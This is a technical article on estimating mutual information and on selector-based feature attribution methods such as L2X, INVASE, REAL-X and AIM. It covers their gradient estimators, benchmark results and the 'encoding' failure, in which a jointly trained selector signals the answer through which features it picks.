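*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that an estimator with n real pairs and n independent pairs cannot guarantee a lower bound on mutual information above log₂ n bits, which is 10 bits for n = 1,024. For an estimator that has only N real pairs, McAllester and Stratos prove a looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 27 bits for 1,024 pairs. Even under the looser limit, certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion pairs.

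An estimator can get past this limit by assuming something about the distribution or by giving up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos gave up the guarantee. They trained one model to predict X and another to predict X from Y, then subtracted the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, and samples give an accurate estimate of the loss, however large, because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But the difference between the two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

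In one test, X and Y were 128-dimensional Gaussian variables that shared 106.3 nats, and each estimator saw 128 samples per training step. The difference of losses gave 104.2 nats, MINE gave 34.6, and InfoNCE gave 4.85, which is ln 128, the most it can return with 128 samples. These are best cases, because every estimator was tuned against the known answer. On pairs of related news articles, the difference of losses gave 120 bits. On shuffled articles, which should share no information, it gave −2.4 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

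McAllester and Stratos use language models to explain why entropy is harder to bound from below than from above. Any model that predicts news text gives an upper bound on the text's entropy. A certified lower bound would prove that no model could ever predict the text better than the bound allows, and a sample of articles cannot prove this.

### How estimators perform in tests

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared seven estimators on data whose mutual information they knew. They started from simple distributions with an exact formula for mutual information. In some tests, they passed X and Y through separate invertible functions, which leave the mutual information unchanged but make the data harder to model. They also paired real images of digits from the same class that were otherwise unrelated.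 The two images in a pair share only the class label, so with ten equally common classes their mutual information is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits.

The table has some of their results for correlated bell-curve variables, with 100,000 training samples. All values are in nats.

| Dimensions of X and of Y | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mutual information | 2 | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| Nearest neighbours (KSG) | 2.00 | 7.38 | 8.93 | 4.95 |
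| MINE | 1.98 | 6.66 | 9.74 | 9.51 |
| InfoNCE | 1.80 | 5.95 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| Diffusion (MINDE-C) | 1.97 | 7.81 | 15.66 | 99.58 |

The InfoNCE estimate levels off at 6.24 nats, the logarithm of 512, and the MINE estimate levels off a little below 10. The nearest-neighbour estimate is the best of the four in one dimension, but it falls as the true value rises from 16 to 128 nats. MINDE-C trains a diffusion model to remove noise from X with and without access to Y, and calculates the mutual information from the difference between the two results. Its estimate does not level off in the same way, but it needs a lot of data. With four dimensions, a true value of 8 nats and only 100 samples, it was 360 nats. The estimate also depends on the shape of the data. When Foresti and colleagues reshaped the 64 bell curves into uniform distributions, which leaves the mutual information at 128 nats, the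 estimate fell from 100 to 50.

Numerical precision is an obstacle as well as sample size. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share 6.56 nats of information, but with a correlation of exactly 1 they share an infinite amount. An error of one millionth in the correlation, about the precision of single-precision arithmetic, can therefore change the estimate from finite to infinite.

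Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case. On raw images of digits, MINE's error was 0.40 nats when the true value was 2.3, and the nearest-neighbour methods and InfoNCE did not finish in the time allowed. On raw colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the neural estimators trained on real and shuffled pairs failed completely. Their errors were at most 0.03 nats when a trained image network first compressed each photograph to 16 numbers.

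Hashmani, Pettee and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information*, got a better result directly from images. They used an invertible network to generate ten sets of 10,000 pairs of CIFAR-like images, with known mutual information between 0.03 and 1.39 nats. All eight neural estimators they tested gave estimates that had a correlation above 0.99 with the true values. But high correlation does not rule out a consistent error in scale, and the mutual information was low in every set. It also came from a single hidden variable that shifted all the inputs of the image generator together, which may be easier to detect than a shared class.

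The strongest evidence that neural estimators can work comes from Abdelaleem and colleagues. They generated X and Y with 500 dimensions each, but all of the shared information, 4 bits, came from ten hidden variables. Their procedure gave a nearly exact estimate from only 256 pairs. It has these steps:

1. Train an estimator such as InfoNCE and track its estimate on held-out data. That estimate rises and then falls as the network starts to memorise its training pairs. Stop at the peak, and use the training estimate from that point.
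2. Increase the number of dimensions into which the network compresses X and Y, until the estimate stops rising.
3. Repeat on smaller and smaller random subsets of the data. If the estimate changes in a straight line as the subsets shrink, extend the line to an infinite sample and report that value with an error range. If it curves, report that estimation has failed.

The procedure estimated the mutual information at 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs of noisy digit images that shared only their class. The true value was about 3.3 bits.

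The procedure works only if the shared information comes from a few hidden variables, the network is flexible enough to find them, and there are enough samples to cover them, but not the full input. With 100 hidden variables instead of ten, and still 4 bits of shared information, the estimate recovered only part of it even from about 100,000 pairs. With 500 variables it failed. Abdelaleem and colleagues also warn that a network poorly suited to the data can give an unreliable estimate even when the line is straight.

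These results are consistent with the log N limit, because the procedure assumes a simple hidden structure and has no guarantee for arbitrary distributions. The mutual information was also small, at most about 10 bits in all their experiments. For 8 bits, they had to replace InfoNCE, which batches of 128 limited to 7 bits, with an estimator that adds noise to the compressed versions of X and Y.

### Infinite information in deterministic networks

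The compression term I(X;Z) is usually infinite when the input X is continuous and Z is a layer of an ordinary network, because such a layer is a deterministic function of its input. Collecting more samples does not solve this problem.

A formula from Foresti and colleagues' benchmark shows why. Let X be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let Z be X plus noise spread evenly between −ε and ε. For ε below one half,

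I(X;Z) = ε − ln(2ε) nats

| Noise ε | I(X;Z) in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 5.7 |
| 0.001 | 9.0 |
| 0.000001 | 18.9 |
| none | infinite |

When Z is a noisy copy of X, reducing the noise by a factor of ten reveals roughly one more decimal digit of X, which adds about 3.32 bits of mutual information. Without noise, Z reveals every digit of X, and a real number has infinitely many, so the mutual information is infinite. Multiplying X by 0.001 does not change this, because it only shifts the decimal point. A single unit of a network can therefore carry infinite information about its input while contributing almost nothing to the prediction.

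Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so the mutual information between a network's input and a layer's output is finite, but its value depends on how the computer rounds. If we treat a data set of 50,000 different images as the whole distribution, every layer that maps different images to different outputs has log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits of information about the input, whatever the network has learned.

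This problem was part of the dispute over whether ordinary training compresses a network's layers. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured I(X;Z) by sorting the units' outputs into bins, and reported that it rose and then fell during training. Saxe and colleagues found that the fall appeared with units whose outputs crowd together at two extremes, but generally not with the more common type whose outputs have no upper limit. Goldfeld and colleagues, in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), argued that the true I(X;Z) in these networks is either infinite or constant, so the changes in the binned values reflected how the outputs clustered, not a change in information. To get a meaningful quantity, they added noise to the network itself. Amjad and Geiger argued in 2018 that the information bottleneck objective for a deterministic network is also either infinite or constant over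 whole regions of parameters, so it gives gradient descent no direction.

Adding noise makes the term finite, but the number of bits then depends on the amount of noise, as in the table. A figure such as 9 bits for a layer therefore describes the layer and the noise together.

### Why the two terms need different methods

The relevance term is small because it cannot exceed the entropy of Y, which is at most 1 bit for a positive or negative review, 3.3 bits for ten classes and 10 bits for a thousand. The compression term can be as large as the entropy of the input, which is up to 784 bits for a 28 × 28 black-and-white image and up to about 3,400 bits for a review of 231 words from a vocabulary of 30,000. For a continuous layer without noise, the compression term has no upper limit.

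Estimators can therefore work with ten classes, but this does not make them accurate enough to choose features. MINE's error on the digit images is 0.40 nats, or 0.58 bits. In the switch example, the best pair of features beats the best single feature by only 0.31 bits, so an error that large could reverse their order. Using a separate estimator for each of 10^17 subsets is also infeasible. The relevance term is simpler to handle because only H(Y|X_S), the average code length, depends on the subset. The loss of any network that predicts Y from the kept features is an upper bound on H(Y|X_S). This gives a lower bound on relevance, which selector methods maximise.

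The compression term needs an upper bound, because the objective penalises that term and a lower bound can be far below the true value. Suppose a method used InfoNCE, which is a lower bound, with 128 candidates to penalise the information in Z. The estimate could never exceed 7 bits, whether Z kept 7 bits or 700, so Z could keep almost all the information about the input without a larger penalty. An upper bound is hard to calculate from samples alone. Noise methods use noise from a chosen distribution, so the exact distribution of Z for each input is known and can be used to calculate an upper bound.

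## Training a network to select informative features

Scoring 10^17 subsets for every film review is infeasible, so selector methods train a network to choose a subset directly. The selector takes the whole input and outputs which features to keep. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the model's output from only those features. Both networks train to minimize the predictor's loss, because a lower loss means the kept features must carry more information about the model's output.

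### The lower bound and its gap

The relevance term is the entropy of the output minus the average code length:

I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) + E[ log₂ P(Y|x_S) ]

Nobody knows the true distribution P(Y|x_S), so the predictor supplies a substitute, q(Y|x_S). Writing P as q × (P/q) splits the second term in two:

E[ log₂ P(Y|x_S) ] = E[ log₂ q(Y|x_S) ] + E[ log₂ ( P(Y|x_S) / q(Y|x_S) ) ]

The last part is the KL divergence of P from q, averaged over inputs. It is never negative, so leaving it out can only lower the total:

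I(X_S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ log₂ q(Y|x_S) ]

The gap between the two sides of this variational bound is the average KL divergence. Chen and colleagues note that the gap closes only when q equals the true conditional distribution. H(Y) does not depend on the selection, so training can ignore it. The remaining term is the negative of the ordinary classification loss.

In the switch example, X2 alone provides 0.189 bits about the output, because Y matches X2 three times in four. A predictor that gives the matching output a probability of 0.75 reaches 0.189 exactly. If it gives 0.9, its average code length is 0.75 × 0.152 + 0.25 × 3.322 = 0.944 bits, and the bound falls to 1 − 0.944 = 0.056 bits. The 0.133-bit gap is the KL divergence of a 75% coin from a 90% coin. At 0.99 the bound is −0.67 bits, which is valid but useless because mutual information is never negative.

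A poor predictor can therefore rank the subsets incorrectly. Suppose the predictor has not learned what the switch does, so it also gives 0.9 to the output that matches X2 when given both X1 and X2. That pair provides 0.5 bits, but its bound is again 0.056. If the same predictor handles X3 correctly, X3 alone scores 0.189 and ranks above the better pair.

Training the two networks together can entrench such a mistake. The predictor improves on the subsets it sees, and the selector moves towards the subsets on which the predictor already does well, so a good subset that the selector rarely chose early in training may stay rare.

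The derivation also assumes a fixed S. When the selector picks S for each input, the bound covers the information in the kept values and the choice of features together, which allows a failure that the next section describes.

### One predictor for every subset

In principle, each subset of features needs its own predictor q, which would mean 211,876 predictors for choosing four image patches out of 49. L2X instead uses a single network for all subsets. Its input keeps the original size, with zeros in place of the dropped features. For text, each word enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding, and L2X sets every number in a dropped word's embedding to zero.

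Using one network takes little compute, but dropped features are set to zero, and zero can also be a real value. The background of a handwritten digit is usually zero, so the predictor cannot distinguish a dropped background patch from a kept one, even though a blank patch on the left side is evidence for a 3 over an 8.

A training step of L2X has four parts.

1. Take a batch of inputs and run the original model on them to get its class probabilities. This requires no true labels.
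2. Run the selector, which gives every feature a score. A random draw turns the scores into a mask with one number per feature.
3. Multiply the input by the mask and run the predictor on the result.
4. Compare the predictor's probabilities with the original model's, and change the parameters of both networks to reduce the loss.

L2X needs only the original model's outputs, so it can explain any model, including one whose parameters are secret. As Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, some other methods use the original model as the predictor. This avoids training a second network, but the model then has to process inputs with blanks, which it wasn't trained on.

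### Gradients through a discrete choice

Step 2 is an obstacle for gradient descent, which relies on how the loss responds to a tiny change in the selector's parameters. If the selector kept the k highest-scoring features, a tiny change would usually leave the selection unchanged, and the gradient would be zero. Occasionally one feature would replace another, and the loss would jump.

L2X replaces the hard choice with a soft one, using the Concrete distribution (the name combines "continuous" and "discrete"). To draw one feature out of d, where feature i should have probability p_i, add random noise to each log-probability:

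G_i = −ln(−ln u_i), where u_i is a random number between 0 and 1

The feature with the largest ln p_i + G_i is the draw, and it is feature i with probability exactly p_i. The soft version gives each feature a weight instead of picking a winner:

C_i = e^((ln p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j e^((ln p_j + G_j)/τ)

The weights add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how close they are to a hard choice. Because all the randomness is in the noise, which does not depend on the selector's parameters, the weights are a smooth function of the scores, and gradients can pass through them.

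Suppose features A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise added to their log probabilities is 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3. B is selected because it has the highest total, −0.204, compared with −0.493 for A. The last column of the table shows how fast B's weight changes as its score changes.

| Temperature τ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Gradient of B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
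| 1 | 0.388 | 0.518 | 0.094 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.627 | 0.021 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the predictor receives a blend of all three features. At 0.01 it receives only B, but the gradient has vanished. If A and B had almost tied, the gradient at 0.01 would have been about 25. Very low temperatures therefore give almost no gradient on most draws and a huge one on a few. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in all their experiments.

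To select k features, L2X makes k independent soft draws and gives each feature the largest weight it received in any of them. If the noise in a second draw is 1.1, −0.4 and 0.5 and the temperature is 0.1, A gets practically all the weight in that draw, and the combined mask is (1.000, 0.947, 0.000).

### From soft masks to a hard explanation

After training, L2X drops the noise and the temperature. For each input, it runs the selector once, ranks the features by score and shows the user the top k. LIME and Kernel SHAP, two popular methods that test many altered copies of each input, need thousands of runs of the original model.

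The networks train on soft masks, which differ from the hard explanations because they let through a little of the features that should be absent. At a temperature of 1, the combined mask in the example is (0.739, 0.518, 0.162), so the predictor receives C at 16% of its size. If C is continuous, shrinking it removes no information, because the predictor can learn to scale it back up. A temperature of 0.1 reduces what gets through to almost nothing in most draws, but not in near ties.

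The k draws are also independent, so they can pick the same feature twice. If features A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two draws pick the same feature 38% of the time, and the predictor then sees one feature instead of two. The final explanation always contains A and B, but two draws pick that pair only 30% of the time. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* relaxes the sampling of a whole subset instead of a single item.

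Redundant features cause another mismatch, because the features with the top k scores are not always the best k features together. Suppose A and B are copies that provide the same 0.6 bits, and C provides a separate 0.1 bits. The best pair is C and either copy, worth 0.7 bits. With two independent draws, the average information is highest when C has a probability of 0.143 and the copies share the remaining 0.857. Any split between the copies gives the same objective value. If A gets the full 0.857, the top two are A and C. If each copy gets half, the top two are A and B, which repeat the same evidence and leave out C.

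### How well L2X did

Chen and colleagues first used artificial data for which they knew the relevant features. Each input had ten random numbers, and one of four formulas set the probability of the label. They trained a neural network on each data set, then used each attribution method to rank the features for 10,000 new inputs. They scored each method by the median rank of the relevant features.

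| Task | What determines the label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | product of features 1 and 2 | L2X, DeepLIFT and SHAP did best |
| Orange skin | sum of the squares of features 1 to 4 | all methods nearly optimal, L2X and LIME the most stable |
| Nonlinear additive | sum of four terms, one for each of features 1 to 4 | L2X did best |
| Switch | feature 1 decides which four others count | L2X did best |

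The XOR task is like the example of two coins whose match determines the output, so a method that scores features one at a time should fail on it.

The nonlinear additive result is harder to interpret because the first term in the published formula is −100 sin(2X1), while the other three together usually add up to a few units. Feature 1 alone therefore determines the label for more than 90% of inputs. A method that ranked only feature 1 highly would be right about most inputs but would score poorly on a test where all four features count as relevant for every input.

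L2X took less time than LIME or SHAP to explain 10,000 inputs, even including its training time. The gap widens with more inputs because L2X trains only once.

For text, Chen and colleagues used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB. When the classifier saw only ten words of each review, with the rest blanked out, its prediction matched the one it made from the full review for just over 90% of the test reviews. This measure is called post-hoc accuracy, and a later section covers objections to it.

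Chen and colleagues also showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the ten words from each of 500 reviews. The workers' judgement of the sentiment matched the classifier's output for 84.4% of the reviews. In an earlier study, people who read the full reviews had an accuracy of 83.3%. But the 84.4% excludes reviews that workers called neutral, so it covers only those whose ten words conveyed some attitude.

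In a second text experiment, L2X selected one sentence per review, out of 10.7 on average, to explain a different network. Post-hoc accuracy was between 84% and 85%, and the workers agreed with the network on 77.4% of the reviews.

For images, they trained a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.7% accuracy. L2X kept four of each image's 49 patches, or 64 of the 784 pixels. The post-hoc accuracy was 95.8%, close to what Panda and colleagues later measured for L2X.

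Chen and colleagues did not report the post-hoc accuracy of any other method on the reviews or digits. Guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%, but ten randomly chosen words might give much higher accuracy, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the result comes from L2X's selection.

### A price for each feature

Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, replaced the fixed k of L2X with a price per feature. Their selector gives each feature its own probability, and a separate random draw decides whether to keep that feature. INVASE minimises the average over inputs of

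KL( P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|x_S) ) + γ|S|

The first term measures how much the prediction from the kept features differs from the prediction from the whole input. P(Y|x) does not depend on the selection, so minimising this term is the same as minimising the average code length, as L2X does. Unlike L2X, the objective adds a penalty of γ for each kept feature, so a feature is worth keeping roughly when it shortens the code by more than γ.

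The predictor in INVASE trains on hard feature selections rather than soft masks. It also receives a list of which features are on or off, according to a summary of the method, *INVASE* (2021), so it can distinguish a dropped feature from one whose value is zero.

Drawing each feature separately has a drawback when features are redundant. If "superb" and "wonderful" are equally good and each has a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the draws keep neither word and another quarter are penalized for keeping both. The selector does better by giving one word a probability near 1 and the other near 0, so training pushes it towards an arbitrary choice between them.

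### Score-function gradients and baselines

Hard choices bring back the problem of the missing gradient. INVASE uses the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE, which comes from reinforcement learning. Let π(S) be the probability that the selector gives to subset S, and let f(S) be the predictor's log-probability for the output, minus γ|S|. Then

gradient of E[ f(S) ] = E[ f(S) × gradient of ln π(S) ]

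The right-hand side does not require differentiating through the choice of subset. The method draws a subset S, computes its score f(S), and changes the selector's parameters in proportion to that score. Averaged over many draws, this gives the correct gradient, but the estimate from a single draw can be very far off.

For example, suppose there is one feature with a keep probability of 0.5. The score is −0.5 if the selector keeps it and −0.6 if not, so keeping it is slightly better. Let the selector's parameter be the log-odds of keeping the feature. The gradient of ln π is then +0.5 when the draw keeps the feature and −0.5 when it does not. The two possible estimates are

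- kept: −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25
- dropped: −0.6 × −0.5 = +0.30

Their average is 0.025, the correct gradient. But each estimate is at least ten times that size, and half have the wrong sign.

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the score leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the gradient of ln π averages to zero. With a baseline of −0.55, the estimates become 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and −0.05 × −0.5 = 0.025, so every draw gives the correct answer. In INVASE, the baseline is a third network that predicts the output from the whole input. Its log-probability measures how easy the input is, so subtracting it keeps the selector from being rewarded for easy inputs or penalized for hard ones.

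A baseline does not solve the problem when there are many features. Suppose each of 100 features improves the score by 0.1 and is kept with probability 0.5. All 100 choices share one score, so the estimate for each feature includes the effects of the 99 others. Even with the ideal baseline, the typical error in one feature's estimate from a single draw is 0.25, ten times the true gradient of 0.025. The method would need to average about 100 draws to reduce the error to the size of the gradient.

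This may explain why INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit when Jethani and colleagues ran it on images of handwritten digits, with each of the 784 pixels as a feature. They concluded that INVASE seems to optimise poorly in high dimensions. Chen and colleagues had chosen the Concrete relaxation over score-function gradients partly because its gradient estimates vary less in practice.

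### REBAR gradients

Concrete gradients are steady but belong to a slightly different problem, with soft masks in place of hard choices. Score-function gradients belong to the right problem but are noisy. REBAR, which Tucker and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the soft mask as a baseline for the hard one. Jethani and colleagues use it to train the selector in their method, REAL-X. For each input:

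1. Draw a soft value for each feature and round it to on or off. The rounded values are the hard mask.
2. Draw a second soft mask at random from those that would round to the same hard mask.
3. Run the predictor on all three masks.
4. Apply the score-function formula to the difference between the hard mask's score and the second soft mask's score.
5. Add the gradient through the first soft mask and subtract the gradient through the second.

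In the one-feature example, the hard mask has a score of −0.5 when the feature is kept. If the soft value is 0.95, the predictor might give a score of −0.505. Step 4 then multiplies a difference of 0.005 instead of −0.5, so this part of the noise shrinks a hundredfold. On average, step 5 adds back exactly what step 4 subtracted, so the estimate is still correct for hard choices.

REAL-X can compute the gradient of its penalty on the number of kept features exactly, without sampling, because the expected number of kept features is the sum of the keep probabilities.

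This requires three runs of the predictor per input instead of one. The benefit depends on how similar the scores of the hard and soft masks are. If the predictor's output for a half-present feature is very different from its output for a whole one, the difference in step 4 stays large.

### Comparing the selectors

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) introduced a newer selector and tested it against L2X, INVASE and REAL-X on nearly the same artificial tasks that Jethani and colleagues had used to compare such methods. In three tasks that both groups used, the inputs have eleven independent features, and the last feature decides which of two formulas sets the label. The table shows the share of relevant features that each method found, as a range over the tasks, and the combined run times for training and explanation that Ellinson and colleagues measured.

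| Method | How the selector gets its gradient | Found (Jethani and colleagues) | Found (Ellinson and colleagues) | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Concrete relaxation | 79–81% | 44–53% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | score function with baseline | 80–86% | 83–90% | 79 minutes |
| REAL-X | REBAR | 94–98% | 88–98% | 76 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | soft masks with random replacements | not tested | 97–99% | 5 seconds |

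The L2X figures differ by about 30 percentage points between the two studies. Jethani and colleagues trained every method for 1,000 passes through the data and chose k by accuracy. Ellinson and colleagues set k to 5, and their run time of 3 seconds suggests much shorter training. Selector methods can evidently be sensitive to such settings, so a comparison with only one L2X set-up gives little evidence of how well L2X can perform.

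L2X also selects the same number of features, k, for every input, a limitation that more training cannot fix. In two of the tasks, three features matter for half of the inputs and five for the other half. With k = 5, L2X selects at least two irrelevant features whenever only three matter, while INVASE and REAL-X can leave them out.

When INVASE missed a relevant feature, it was usually the switch, for reasons the next section explains. REAL-X avoids this problem by training its predictor differently, so its advantage over INVASE in the table does not come from REBAR alone.

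### One weight per class

L2X's ranking of the words in a review can also change with k, the number of words it is trained to keep. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) examine this limitation in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*. A word in the top five when k is five may not even be in the top ten when k is ten. Their method, AIM, needs no k in training and explains every class at once.

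AIM has three networks. The selector gives each feature a keep probability and draws soft masks with a Concrete relaxation. The predictor is trained to reproduce the original model's output from the masked input, and its training objective is the lower bound from the beginning of this section. The explainer outputs a table with one weight for each combination of feature and class. For any mask, the sum of the kept features' weights should predict the original model's output for the masked input. The explanation lists the features with the highest weights for the class in question, and the user chooses how many to list.

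With ten words selected from each film review, post-hoc accuracy was 99.62% for AIM, 84.80% for L2X and 79.00% for LIME. L2X scored lower than in its original test, possibly because the classifier differed from the one Chen and colleagues used. AIM trained in 11 minutes and L2X in 7, while LIME took over nine hours.

Comparing AIM with L2X by post-hoc accuracy gives AIM an advantage. Post-hoc accuracy measures how the original model responds to masked inputs. AIM learns from those responses during training, while L2X never runs the original model on masked inputs during training.

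Thirty students also guessed the sentiment of 50 reviews from ten words of each. Excluding reviews they found neutral, they were right for 90.10% of reviews with the words AIM selected, 84.13% with LIME's and 83.03% with L2X's. Vo and colleagues used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the test does not measure how well the words explain the classifier's mistakes.

In the multi-class experiments, AIM selected ten words for the positive class and ten for the negative class from the same review. The classifier predicted positive from the positive words, and negative from the negative words, for over 98% of the reviews in each case. Fewer than 1% of the words overlapped. Almost any review therefore contains ten words that would lead this classifier to a positive prediction and ten that would lead it to a negative one. Finding ten words that reproduce its prediction is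 thus weak evidence that they were the reason for it.

With four news topics instead of two sentiments, the classifier predicted the intended class from the selected words between 55% and 85% of the time, depending on the topic.

### Replacing part of each feature

Ellinson and colleagues avoid discrete choices altogether. Their selector outputs a mask m between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the predictor sees

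m × (original value) + (1 − m) × (random value)

Hide&Seek trains a network to output a mask value m for each feature, which sets how much of the feature's value is kept and how much is replaced by a random value. The random value comes from the same feature in the rest of the data. This mixture is a smooth function of m, so gradients pass through it without Concrete noise or score functions. A feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5. Macdonald and colleagues used the same mixture in their rate-distortion method, but they optimised the mask separately for each input.

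With random values instead of zeros, shrinking a feature removes some of its information. At m = 0.16, the predictor cannot scale the value back up without also scaling up the noise.

Ellinson and colleagues also found that a high penalty per feature early in training can trap the networks in poor solutions. They therefore raise this penalty, γ, gradually with the square of the training time, so that halfway through training it is a quarter of its final value.

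Independent features are an easy case for this method, because a random replacement value is then always consistent with the values of the kept features. Ellinson and colleagues tested a harder case with real data on 30,000 credit card customers, in which bills and payments from successive months are highly correlated, and generated artificial labels from known formulas. On the three tasks with a switch, Hide&Seek had the best balance between finding relevant features and avoiding irrelevant ones, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. On the task that used a sum of squares, it found 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them and no irrelevant ones.

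For photographs, single pixels make poor explanations even when the selection is accurate, because people recognise regions rather than scattered dots. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) selects groups of features instead. Its classifier makes its predictions from the masked image, so the explanation shows the evidence the classifier had and doesn't need to approximate a separate model.

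## Selectors that reveal the answer by which features they pick

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let the selector keep only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time from that pixel alone, compared with 97.8% for a classifier given the whole image. They then gave the same pixels to a predictor that had not been trained with the selector, and its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

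A selector can reveal which of ten digits an image shows by the position of a single pixel, even though that pixel's value could not distinguish them. The selector reads the whole image, so it can work out the digit and then keep a pixel in a different place for each digit. During joint training, the predictor learns which position goes with which digit. The selector is then doing the classification, and the pixel it shows the user has nothing to do with why the image looks like a 3. Researchers call this failure "encoding".

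Encoding scores well under L2X and INVASE because the bound these methods maximise also counts the information in the choice of features.

### How much a choice of features can carry

A mask that keeps at most one of 784 pixels can take 785 forms, more than enough to encode ten digits. Jethani and colleagues generalize this in a lemma. Suppose the input completely determines the output, there are at least as many features as classes, and the selector is penalized for each feature it keeps. Then a jointly trained selector and predictor at their optimum keep at most one feature per input. This is because a code with at most one feature already lets the predictor get every answer right, so keeping more features only adds to the penalty. Any explanation that highlights the strokes of the digit therefore has a higher loss than the code.

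A selector can also encode uncertain outputs, because each mask can stand for a whole set of class probabilities. With two classes, the position of one selected pixel could convey the probability of a class in steps of about 0.0013. There are more than 300,000 masks with up to two pixels.

L2X fixes the number of selected features, k, and has no penalty per feature, but its selections can also encode the answer. Choosing four of 49 image patches can carry up to 17.7 bits, and choosing ten of 231 words about 56 bits, while a positive or negative verdict needs only one. Jethani and colleagues reasonably set k to the smallest value that kept accuracy within 5% of the full classifier's, which was 1 because of encoding.

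Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, uses an example equivalent to the earlier pair of fair coins to isolate the effect. The output depends on whether the coins match, and neither coin alone is informative. If the selector shows the first coin when they match and the second when they differ, the choice of coin reveals the output, so the explanation carries the full bit. Karner concludes that Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues, which links the best subset for a single input to the highest mutual information, overlooks the information in the mask. Either coin alone leaves a code length of 1 bit for the output, so always showing the first coin satisfies the theorem's rule for single inputs, even though it gives 0 bits of mutual information and switching coins gives 1.

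Feature values can carry less information about the output than such a code. Karner considers an output that is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian features. The values of a fixed set of features must account for 93.75% of the output's variance to provide 2 bits about it. The choice of one feature out of four can carry 2 bits regardless of the features' values.

Joint training does not always produce a pure code. L2X's high post-hoc accuracy on reviews and digits was measured with the original model, which never trained with the selector and so could not have learned a code. The selected words and patches must therefore have carried real evidence.

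### Features that only steer the prediction

Encoding also removes features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features, and X1 in the switch example is one. Their second lemma covers outputs computed by a decision tree in which branching features lead to different groups of features, and each group determines the output in its own way. A jointly trained selector that is penalized for each feature it selects does better if it leaves out the features used only for branching. Each branch ends in a different group, so the predictor can identify the branch from the group, and including the branching feature would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

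Their medical example uses troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging best predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A jointly trained selector could show the heart image for some patients and the X-ray for others, without ever showing the troponin result that determined the choice.

In the switch example, the output copies X2 if X1 is 0 and X3 if X1 is 1. The table compares five selectors. Its third column gives the bits the explanation provides to a jointly trained predictor. The fourth scores the same selections with the true P(Y|x_S), which uses only the values shown.

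| What the selector shows | Features shown on average | Bits, jointly trained predictor | Bits, true P(Y\|x_S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 if Y is 1, nothing if Y is 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 if Y is 1, X3 if Y is 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.189 |
| X2 if X1 is 0, X3 if X1 is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.585 |
| X1 and X2 if X1 is 0, X1 and X3 if X1 is 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| always X2 | 1 | 0.189 | 0.189 |

The jointly trained predictor is equally accurate with each of the first four selectors, so the penalty per selected feature determines their ranking. The selector with the lowest penalty shows X1 half the time and conveys the answer only through which features it picks. When the selectors are scored with the true probabilities instead, those that show a pair of features without encoding the answer in their choice rank first.

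Scoring with the true probabilities also gives 0.585 bits to the selector that shows X2 or X3 and hides X1, about three times what any fixed single feature can provide. The feature it shows always equals the output, so a receiver who sees only that feature always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.75, which scores 0.585 bits. A fixed choice of X2 disagrees with the output one time in four, which lowers its average to 0.189 bits. The difference of 0.396 bits comes from the selector's use of X1, which the receiver never sees. This scoring therefore gives pure codes no credit but still rewards a selector for hiding the switch when only one feature is allowed.

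### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues prevent this by training the predictor on random masks instead of the selector's choices. For each training input, a fair coin toss decides whether each feature is kept or hidden, and the predictor learns to predict Y from the features that remain. The tosses don't depend on the input, so the positions of the kept features carry no information about the answer. For each mask, the predictor does best by outputting the true P(Y|x_S).

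They use such a predictor in two ways. EVAL-X is a scoring tool, a separate network trained on random masks that judges the selections of any method. It produced the 11.4% for L2X. REAL-X is a selector method. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of inputs and hide each feature with a probability of one half.
2. Change the predictor's parameters so that it predicts the output better from these randomly masked inputs.
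3. Run the selector on the same inputs to get its own masks.
4. Change only the selector's parameters, so as to raise the predictor's log-probability for the output minus γ for each kept feature.

The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so the two networks cannot learn a shared code in which the choice of features reveals the answer. Training the predictor first and the selector afterwards gave similar results.

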